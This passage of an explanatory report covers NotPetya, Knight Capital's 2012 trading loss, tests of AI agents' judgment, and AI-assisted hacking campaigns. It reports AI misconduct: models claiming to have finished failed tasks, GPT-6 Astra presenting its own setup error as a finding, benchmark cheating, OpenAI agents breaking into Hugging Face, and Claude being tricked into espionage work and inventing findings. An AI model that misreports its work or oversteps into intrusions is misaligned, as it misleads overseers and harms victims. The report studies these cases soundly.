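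Axios also cites the security company ESET's claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The 80% is probably a share of infected computers. If it were a share of the financial losses, and the $10 billion total were right, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, about 7% of its national income that year.

### Who did it

Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military on 15 February 2018. The White House followed within hours, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. Australia also blamed Russia. Russia denied the charge and pointed out that the attack had hit Russian computers too (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

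In October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors allege that four of them developed parts of NotPetya. They also accuse the officers' unit of causing blackouts in Ukraine before NotPetya and of attacking the 2018 Winter Olympics after it. No court has tested these accusations.

### Misjudgment or indifference

NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine, but it also did a lot of damage elsewhere. The attackers may have expected a program that entered through Ukrainian tax software to stay mostly in Ukraine, or they may have known it would spread and not cared. The difference matters for prevention, because a better forecast would have changed their plan only if they had misjudged the spread.

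The choice of M.E.Doc is some evidence that the attackers misjudged how far NotPetya would spread. Few companies without business in Ukraine had any reason to use the software, and attackers who wanted victims everywhere could have found a better starting point. The Russian victims also support misjudgment, since officers indifferent to Danish shipping might still have preferred to spare companies at home. Moscow cited those victims as proof of its innocence, but they are at least as good evidence of a miscalculation.

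However, Britain's cyber security centre saw signs of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability". People who had studied how Ukrainian companies update their software could probably have guessed that some of those companies had foreign parent companies. But skill at breaking into networks doesn't guarantee skill at predicting consequences, as Morris had shown.

The missing safeguards are stronger evidence of indifference. Morris had tried to restrain his worm, which counted against indifference in his case. NotPetya had almost no such restraints, although Stuxnet had shown seven years earlier that a program could check where it was before doing harm. Criminal gangs in Russia also routinely make their malware skip computers set to Russian. So the attackers had easy, familiar ways to protect outsiders, or at least their own compatriots, and didn't use them. They may never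 have thought about outsiders at all, which is hard to tell apart from not caring about them.

The attackers may also have wanted to hit some of the foreign companies. Ashmore writes in *Gavin Williamson accuses Russia of 'ripping up rule book' with cyber attacks* that the attack also targeted firms that trade with Ukraine, including Maersk. Frightening away foreign investors would serve a campaign to weaken the country. This motive explains why Maersk was hit, but it is a poor explanation for Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital system with no obvious trade with Ukraine. The attackers could have welcomed the damage to firms like Maersk and given no thought to victims like Heritage Valley.

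Internal records would largely settle whether the planners misjudged how far the program would spread or were indifferent to it. If they had predicted a few hundred infections abroad, or had tested the program only on a model of a single Ukrainian firm, misjudgment would be the better explanation. A memo proposing a geographic limit, with a superior's note rejecting it, would establish indifference. The announcement of the indictment lists who allegedly built which component, but includes nothing about how far the officers expected the program to spread.

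The makers' conduct afterwards is the next best evidence, and it is ambiguous. Morris tried to send out a warning within hours, whereas no public record shows NotPetya's makers trying to stop it or help its victims. But a warning would have exposed an operation disguised as crime. The unit's alleged later attacks are also hard to interpret. The one on the Olympics, where the computers served people from dozens of countries, suggests little concern for bystanders. It was narrower than NotPetya, but it also had a narrower target, so its size doesn't show whether the officers had become more careful. On balance, indifference explains more than misjudgment, mainly because of the missing safeguards. The makers may also have misjudged how far the program would spread, since people who don't care about that have little reason to work it out correctly.

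### Limiting spread and limiting effect

The harm such a program does to outsiders can be written roughly as

harm = computers reached × share on which it acts × damage to each

A limit on spread reduces the first term, and a limit on effect reduces the other two. Stuxnet reached about 40,000 computers outside Iran, but its sabotage routine acted on almost none of them, so the product was small. NotPetya's destructive routine acted on almost every computer it reached. Its makers had restricted only where it started, so nothing reduced the damage once it spread beyond Ukraine.

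Limits on effect are also easier to get right than limits on spread. Symantec thinks Stuxnet's makers must have built a replica of the target equipment to test their code. With such a replica, a team can change the model of controller or the number of drives and see whether the sabotage routine stays idle. The result is yes or no, so the task is checkable. Whether a limit on spread holds depends on how contractors use their laptops and which companies connect their offices, which no laboratory can replicate. Predicting spread takes open-ended judgment about scope, and that judgment failed with the Morris worm in 1988 and very possibly again with NotPetya in 2017.

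Limits on a program's effects also have weaknesses. They must cover everything the program does, including copying itself, because copying alone was enough for Morris's worm to bring machines to a halt. They depend on someone knowing the target in great detail and caring about everyone else, and testing can't provide that knowledge or concern.

Precision also has a drawback for the attacker. The early version of Stuxnet required such exact conditions that, as Langner points out, any change in the plant's layout could have made it useless, and Iran did later change the layout. A team under pressure for results therefore has a reason to relax its limits. Stuxnet's makers eventually relaxed the limits on copying, and the later versions exposed the operation.

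## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software update. Knight was a market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell shares so that brokers' customers could always trade, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. While filling 212 small customer orders, its software sent millions of orders to the market over about 45 minutes. The software only traded shares, which was its purpose, whereas Morris's worm and NotPetya had entered other people's computers without permission. Nobody at Knight meant any harm.

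The fullest public account of the incident is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the engineer John Allspaw warns against treating the order as a full explanation, because the SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules. The order is much better evidence of what the software did than of why the staff acted as they did.

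### An update that missed one server

The New York Stock Exchange planned to launch a trading programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The SEC had approved it only on 3 July. To take part, Knight needed new code in SMARS, the system that sent its orders to the exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent those wherever shares were available.

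The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so that after the update it would start the new function instead. This was safe only if every server had the update, because on any other server the setting would still start Power Peg.

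SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. Allspaw asks why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the code, which the SEC doesn't explain. Whether eight servers hold the same code is easy to check, since a simple program can compare the files.

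### The missing stop condition

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it. The move disabled Power Peg's stop condition, and Knight did not retest Power Peg afterwards. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody ran Power Peg.

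Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and Power Peg buys 100 at a time. It should stop after the fifth purchase, but without a working count of the shares bought, it keeps buying, and Knight ends up with shares that no customer asked for. Another part of Knight's systems registered that the customers' orders were complete but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Neither fault would have done much damage alone. If Power Peg had still been able to count filled shares, the eighth server would have stopped after filling its customers' orders. If the technician had updated all eight servers, Power Peg would not have run.

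### Ten million dollars a minute

The SEC counted more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks. In the other 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. The next day, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported Knight's initial estimate of its loss, $440 million. By October Knight put the loss at $461.1 million, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012).

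| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per minute | $461.1 million / 45 | about $10.2 million |
| Loss per customer order | $461.1 million / 212 | about $2.2 million |
| Trades per customer order | 4 million / 212 | about 19,000 |
| Trades per second | 4 million / 2,700 | about 1,500 |
| Shares per trade | 397 million / 4 million | about 100 |
| Growth in positions per minute | $6.65 billion / 45 | about $148 million |

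Other accounts differ slightly from the SEC's order. The order gives a figure of 4 million executions, while a press release that the SEC (2013) issued the same day mentions more than 4 million orders. These are different measures, because one order can produce several trades or none. Bloomberg News, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the old software multiplied trades by 1,000. That fits the SEC's figures only if a customer order normally took about 19 trades, which seems high for small orders.

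The loss per minute is also only an average over the trading period. As Popper explains, Knight appears to have lost the money when it sold overvalued shares back into the market, after its own buying had helped raise their prices. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. The final loss was about 7% of the value of Knight's positions, so it depended mainly on how large they had grown before the trading stopped.

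The loss exceeded Knight's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. Investors rescued the firm with $400 million and took control of most of it. Some other traders got worse prices because of the unintended trades, and some got better ones. The episode ruined or nearly ruined one company, but it fell far short of a catastrophe.

### Why the staff did not stop it

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Between 8:01 and the open, one of its systems sent 97 emails about SMARS containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". A separate set of orders, meant for trading before the open, triggered them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that uses Knight as a case, nevertheless describes them as alerts that went untreated. Someone who did open one might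 have been reassured, since Knight wanted Power Peg disabled.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alarms, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Exchange officials noticed the problem and phoned Knight at about 9:35, but its traders and supervisors struggled to locate the fault, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Bloomberg's sources said that staff went through eight sets of software before they found it. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported in the New York Times that trading volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first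 minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the average.

Knight's system kept trading while staff tried to diagnose the problem. They could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards, but the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do that. SMARS accounted for perhaps a tenth of Knight's trading, so the firm could probably have kept much of its business running without it. Market makers have a duty to stay in the market, with an exception for major errors. Fortune (2012) treats this duty as a partial excuse, since other fast traders can leave at the first sign of trouble. According to the Journal's sources, the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off. People were also slow to stop the OpenAI agents that later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

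In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders still carried the "yes" setting and those servers began running Power Peg too. The SEC doesn't say when this happened. The rise in volume until 9:58 would fit a fault that spread from one server to eight, but it could have other causes.

Allspaw points out that reverting to the last working version is a normal response when new software fails. It was a reasonable first guess, but at Knight the old version contained the fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless lists automated rollback among the controls that the case shows are needed. Automated rollback would have caused the same problem sooner unless it also restored the old meaning of the setting in incoming orders.

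### Authorised orders at machine speed

Defences against malicious software mostly detect unauthorised actions. They would not have helped here, because Knight had permission to trade and the exchanges received valid orders from a firm they knew. However, many of the orders did break rules, because they were short sales that Knight had mislabelled and had placed without arranging to borrow the shares. These breaches were unplanned results of the fault.

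The router also worked well, finding buyers and sellers for 397 million shares in less than an hour. A slower or less reliable router would have lost less money. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's commentary site, argues that Knight's systems were so fast and effective that there was little time to stop them.

The effect of speed is easy to see if the loss is written as

loss = trades per minute × minutes until someone stops it × average loss per trade

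Knight made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 on each. A clerk with the same missing stop condition who entered one trade every ten seconds would make 270 trades in that time and, at $115 each, lose about $31,000. The actual loss would be even lower, since so few trades would barely move prices. The clerk would also probably wonder why a customer who wanted 500 shares now had 5,000. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), a paper on fast trading, similarly argues that when people handled every order, they would have caught such failures sooner.

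Better staff would have helped only up to a point. If Knight had disconnected SMARS as soon as the exchange phoned at 9:35, five minutes of trading at the average rate would already have cost about $51 million. The real figure would probably have been lower, because trading started well below its later peak. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, note that the fastest trading programs respond to one another within millionths of a second, which leaves little time for people to intervene. Only an automatic check could have stopped Knight's orders within the first few seconds.

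### The limits that regulators required

US regulators already required such checks. Under the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 and in force from the following year, brokers had to block certain orders before they reached an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers orders that would take a firm past a preset capital limit, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

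Knight had assigned a limit of $2 million to the account where the unwanted positions collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading within a second, or within ten seconds if they grew at only a tenth of that rate at first. At the 7% loss Knight suffered, $2 million of positions would have cost it about $140,000.

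A check for duplicates could have acted sooner. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. For the customer who wanted 500 shares, this check would have blocked the sixth purchase of 100. It would not have needed any information about Power Peg, the missed server or the state of the market.

Limits on the size or price of a single order would have helped much less. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so each one looked ordinary. Knight had a price limit that kept orders within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it didn't apply to the 212 customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Even if it had applied, it would have allowed any number of trades within that range.

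Knight believed it complied with the rule. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which is a checkable task. It hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. One of its trading groups even had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under the rule.

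Allspaw objects that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" get their meaning from the outcome, so controls seem adequate until the day of an accident. A commenter on his essay replied that the SEC had required checks on orders years before the accident. Allspaw's objection is fair for the missed server and the unread emails, which look much more important now than they would have on the day. It is weaker as a defence of the missing checks on capital and duplicate orders, because the SEC's rule required both.

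These limits substitute for judgment during an emergency, but choosing them still takes judgment. SEC staff said in 2014 that setting a capital limit takes "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. A limit that is too low interrupts legitimate trading, while one that is too high permits a ruinous loss. But people can choose the limit beforehand, when they have time to think and consult colleagues.

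Automatic stops can also do harm when many firms use them at once. Min and Borch describe the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Many trading programs received data that looked unreliable and halted, as their designers had intended. This left fewer buyers and made the fall worse. Prices recovered after the main futures exchange halted all its trading for five seconds. One firm's withdrawal is much less dangerous, so the crash is a weak argument against a limit at Knight.

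A numerical limit also suited Knight's problem unusually well, because the firm already recorded its positions in dollars. A program could compare their total with $2 million without understanding what had gone wrong. Nobody kept a running total of what other investors lost through the distorted prices, so no limit could have applied to those losses.

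## Project Vend and other tests of practical judgment

Knight's trading software had no judgment, so people had to choose its limits in advance. An AI agent makes some of these choices itself. If a company tells it to run a shop, it decides what to buy, which customers to believe and when a job is finished. In the spring of 2025 a leading model did this badly enough to lose money on a small office shop. The best models of late 2026 are much better, but their work is still not good enough for an employer to accept from a person.

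### A shop run by Claude

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, and nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius. Willison's blog post, also called *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and exchange messages with customers.

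Claudius lost money. It didn't look up what the metal cubes cost, and Anthropic later explained that mischievous employees had also goaded it into selling them at a loss. A price list would supply the missing information, but it wouldn't help a shopkeeper who gives in whenever a customer pushes. Claudius also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it emailed company security and asked them to find it by the vending machine. It went back to normal after concluding that the day was April Fools' Day. Anthropic couldn't explain the episode or the recovery.

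Anthropic decided it would not hire Claudius, but thought most of the failures could be fixed. It blamed them on missing tools and on training that had made the model too eager to please.

Later results partly support that diagnosis. Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss became rare as this second phase went on. But The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Claudius could still be manipulated and still made legal errors. A shop can make money overall while some customers cheat it. Anthropic also changed the models and the tools over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgment.

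Project Vend tested whether a model could work out what people want and whether it could plan against people who respond to what it does. The second test is unusual because few others include real people trying to trick the model. But Anthropic has since replaced all the models involved, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

### Simulated workdays

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes the newest comparable test, a trial of 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. The models had to keep up with changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the other models completed fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, luck could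 account for much of the gap between the top two, but not for the gap between them and the bottom 13.

ORGWorld mainly measures whether a model can work out what people want as the day's priorities change. The model has less to judge for itself because somebody at the imaginary organisation has already set rules about what is off limits.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* provides less favorable evidence about whether models know when to stop or ask for help. The software company's benchmark scores models on office workflows that run across several applications, and a model passes only if every check on the final result succeeds. In one analysis, the model reported that it had finished the job in 72% of the failures by Anthropic's Opus, 84% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by Google's Gemini. A model's own report is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs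 help. The percentages cover only failed tasks, so they don't measure how often each model failed. They also don't distinguish failures the model missed from those it noticed but reported as successes.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Simulations leave out much of the context that makes real jobs hard, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

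The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, where Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

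Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, had found a similar split in February. Across 40 projects, most recent models did well on structured tasks, but their results varied considerably on tasks that needed judgment.

Epoch repeated its comparison in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. That index combines many benchmarks, so even the models with the best benchmark results could not do the job unsupervised.

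This is the most direct evidence that current AI judges poorly, but it has limits. Epoch's tasks come from one small research group, and they mostly measure whether a model can work out what colleagues want. The token budget also tested whether the model could recognise its own mistake. The standard is also strict, since people's first drafts often need revision.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about practical uses of AI, has a higher opinion of Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the model for the most impressive thing it could make for readers. From that one request, it produced a video that he thought showed expert human judgment. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence and says that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors. This is one early user's impression, and his definition of general intelligence leaves out dealing with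 other people. It is still consistent with Epoch's results, because a model that meets two-thirds of an employer's requirements will sometimes do excellent work, and such an open request lets it choose something it does well.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Code that passes automated tests may still not be good enough to use. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, to review changes that had passed an automated test. AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written the changes, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR does not treat this result as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

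Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) launched it in June, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with larger tasks and stricter marking. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions deliberately leave things out, so a model has to infer that it should follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that would catch real bugs. If the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the model should fix both. FrontierCode 2.0 therefore measures two parts of judgment, working out what people want and judging scope, though only scope within one program.

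Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored lowest of the eight models Cognition compared, with 17.7%. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

These scores can understate how often solutions succeed. A solution gets zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise it gets a weighted share of the marks. Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% therefore means that at least 45.5% of its attempts met all the essential requirements. If those attempts averaged 90%, about 51% succeeded. In June, Cognition had reported a best score of 13.4% on the hardest tasks. *FrontierCode* (2026), by the software company Hyrax, wrongly concluded that maintainers would reject the other 86.6% of changes. The true share could not have been higher than that and was probably lower.

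The standard is also higher than the one human contributors had to meet, so work as good as theirs could fall short of a perfect score. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference answer differs from the change the project adopted, and Cognition's checks often found small faults in the adopted changes.

Low scores may also reflect limited coding skill. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents the company's coding model, which trailed GPT-6 Astra by only 3.3 points on FrontierCode 1.1 but by 18.9 on version 2.0. SWE-2 also trailed by 30.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4, whose difficult tasks come with very full instructions that leave little to infer. Its trouble with FrontierCode 2.0 may have been due as much to the size and difficulty of the tasks as to the missing instructions.

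### GPT-5.6 Sol as a research assistant

In August 2026, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had to rely on an AI's judgment while investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

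*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits. Copies of the model directed further copies, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators say this let them understand the incident dramatically faster than they otherwise could have.

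But the AI analysts also made errors and poor judgment calls that the investigators did not catch for some time. The analysts' reports were hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so the investigators worry that their own account is too charitable to the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had also been involved in the break-in. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them.

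The model was capable. In June, METR (2026) had tested it on software tasks to estimate how long a task it could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to the technology news site eWEEK (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours, longer than a working day, if METR counted cheating as failure. If cheating counted as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, which is too high for the test to measure reliably.

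Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This is an expert impression, since no human team did the same work. Better prompts improved the results somewhat, which suggests that the model had some abilities it didn't use by default. The work required understanding what readers needed to know and recognizing when a conclusion was uncertain, and the model was weak at both.

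The case also shows how people can lose track of work they are supposed to direct. The investigators tried to check samples, but short passages made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. They had to defer to the model on much of the analysis, even though they knew it was unreliable.

### How quickly scores are rising

Two OpenAI models released a few months apart allow a rough comparison of progress on different kinds of task. The figures for the first three tests come from Cognition, and OpenAI reports the fourth.

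| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 (fully specified tasks) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (code a maintainer would accept) | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (office work on a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 |

The largest gain was on fully specified tasks, as Wei's "verifier's law" would predict. But the score on DeepSWE, which is also a coding test, hardly changed, so the table doesn't show that checkable skills always improve faster. Scores on less clearly specified work are also rising by several points within months. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes for each office task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

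Grading each task as pass or fail makes Epoch's progress results look slow. AI failed every task in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier test on one researcher's work. The November models still fail by that standard, but pass-or-fail grading doesn't show how much closer they have come. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that work. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average score down.

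Planning has improved especially quickly in games. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen tested models on Slay the Spire, a card game in which early choices affect fights much later. Models could barely win a few months earlier, but they now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. However, the game's opponents follow fixed rules, while a human opponent can notice what a model is doing and change tactics.

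### Harm to people outside the task

None of these tests measures how a model weighs harm to outsiders, because each grades only what the model delivers within a single shop, office or software project. FrontierCode 2.0 comes closest on scope, but it checks for effects on other parts of the same program, not on people outside the project who depend on it.

Test designers could add an outsider whom the instructions never mention and see whether the model protects that person, but they would still be testing only for harms they had thought of. A high score on office work is therefore weak evidence about what an agent would do when the easiest way to finish a job injures someone else.

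## An espionage campaign in which people made the key decisions

An AI whose work no employer would accept unsupervised can still do a lot of harm under supervision. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

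Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the technical steps of each break-in. The people running the campaign made a few decisions about each target and left the rest to the model.

### Who decided what

These people, whom Anthropic calls operators, chose which organisations to attack. Claude then surveyed each network with almost no guidance. When it found a possible way in, it wrote up its findings, and an operator decided whether to go ahead. Operators also approved the use of stolen passwords to reach sensitive systems and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. Afterwards the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

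The operators therefore supplied most of the judgment that models tend to lack. They set the purpose and scope and decided when to continue. Nobody weighed the harm to the victims. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work, but the operators deceived it about what the work was for.

Anthropic gives example times for two stages of an attack:

| Stage | Claude's time | Operators' time | Operators' share |
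|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | about 3 to 4% |
| Searching a database and taking data | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | about 4 to 5% |

The last column compares the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. These shares are well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people, perhaps because the larger figure includes setting up the campaign. Anthropic says it based its estimates on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't give the calculation.

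The share of the work Claude did is a poor measure of how much control it had. If the operators had refused permission every time, Claude would still have done nearly all the work, but the group would have stolen nothing.

The operators may also have had less control than the list of approvals suggests, because Claude supplied most of the information behind their decisions. It sorted the stolen data by value to an intelligence service and recommended what to take. An operator who spent 20 minutes reviewing six hours of work must have relied heavily on Claude's summary, much as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in later had to defer to GPT-5.6 Sol.

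### False and exaggerated findings

That information was often wrong, because Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic says that the operators had to validate every result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It doesn't say how many findings were false or how much time the operators lost. Careful validation is hard to fit into reviews of a few minutes, so either the operators skipped some checks or the example times don't include them.

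Some of these errors should be easier to eliminate than others. Software can test whether a password works, so it can take over that part of the validation. No quick test can settle whether a document would interest an intelligence service, because that depends on what the service already knows and wants.

False results were still common a year later. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws. Within days, people had published hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited the flaws, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Most of the programs didn't work, and AI had probably written them. They could still help an attacker, who can try them all and needs only one that works.

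### Criticism of Anthropic's report

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had claimed too much on too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that existing tools could already do what the report described, and that outsiders had little way to validate it. In particular, Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools or computers the attackers used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have hit them too.

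Other critics doubted that Claude had been as autonomous as Anthropic said. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports such doubts from several independent experts and quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Live Science also found experts divided over whether the AI or people had driven the attack.

Beaumont's complaint about the missing indicators is strong, since potential victims needed them. But indicators would not have settled how autonomous the attack was, because they show which tools and computers the attackers used, not who decided to use them. The best evidence of who made those decisions is the record of what the operators asked Claude to do, which Anthropic holds. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making Claude look powerful, although a report that Claude helped spies and invented findings seems unlikely to attract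 customers.

The dispute about how autonomous the campaign was is partly about wording. Anthropic calls it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but also describes people approving each escalation. Both can be true if "executed" refers only to the technical steps. The phrase would mislead a reader who took it to mean that Claude ran the campaign.

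Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism by including indicators of compromise for several cases in its September 2026 threat report. Google and two smaller security companies have also described attacks that relied heavily on AI agents, which makes Anthropic's 2025 account more plausible but doesn't confirm its figures.

### Whether people still made these decisions in 2026

In most of the campaigns documented since then, people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, but they gave up much of their control over whether each break-in should go further.

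Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 by state groups, criminals and lone individuals. According to the report, people generally set the targets and reviewed what the AI took. Anthropic selected the most notable cases it had found, so they probably involve more automation than ordinary misuse does.

A Russian espionage group in the report targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or with military drones. The operator mostly adjusted the automated routines when needed. Another group, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Its members chose the kinds of organisation to examine, and the agents' findings added new candidates to the list. Some of its agents kept working while their owners were away, but people took part directly in the break-ins.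 CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits two undergraduates with part of this operation, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates.

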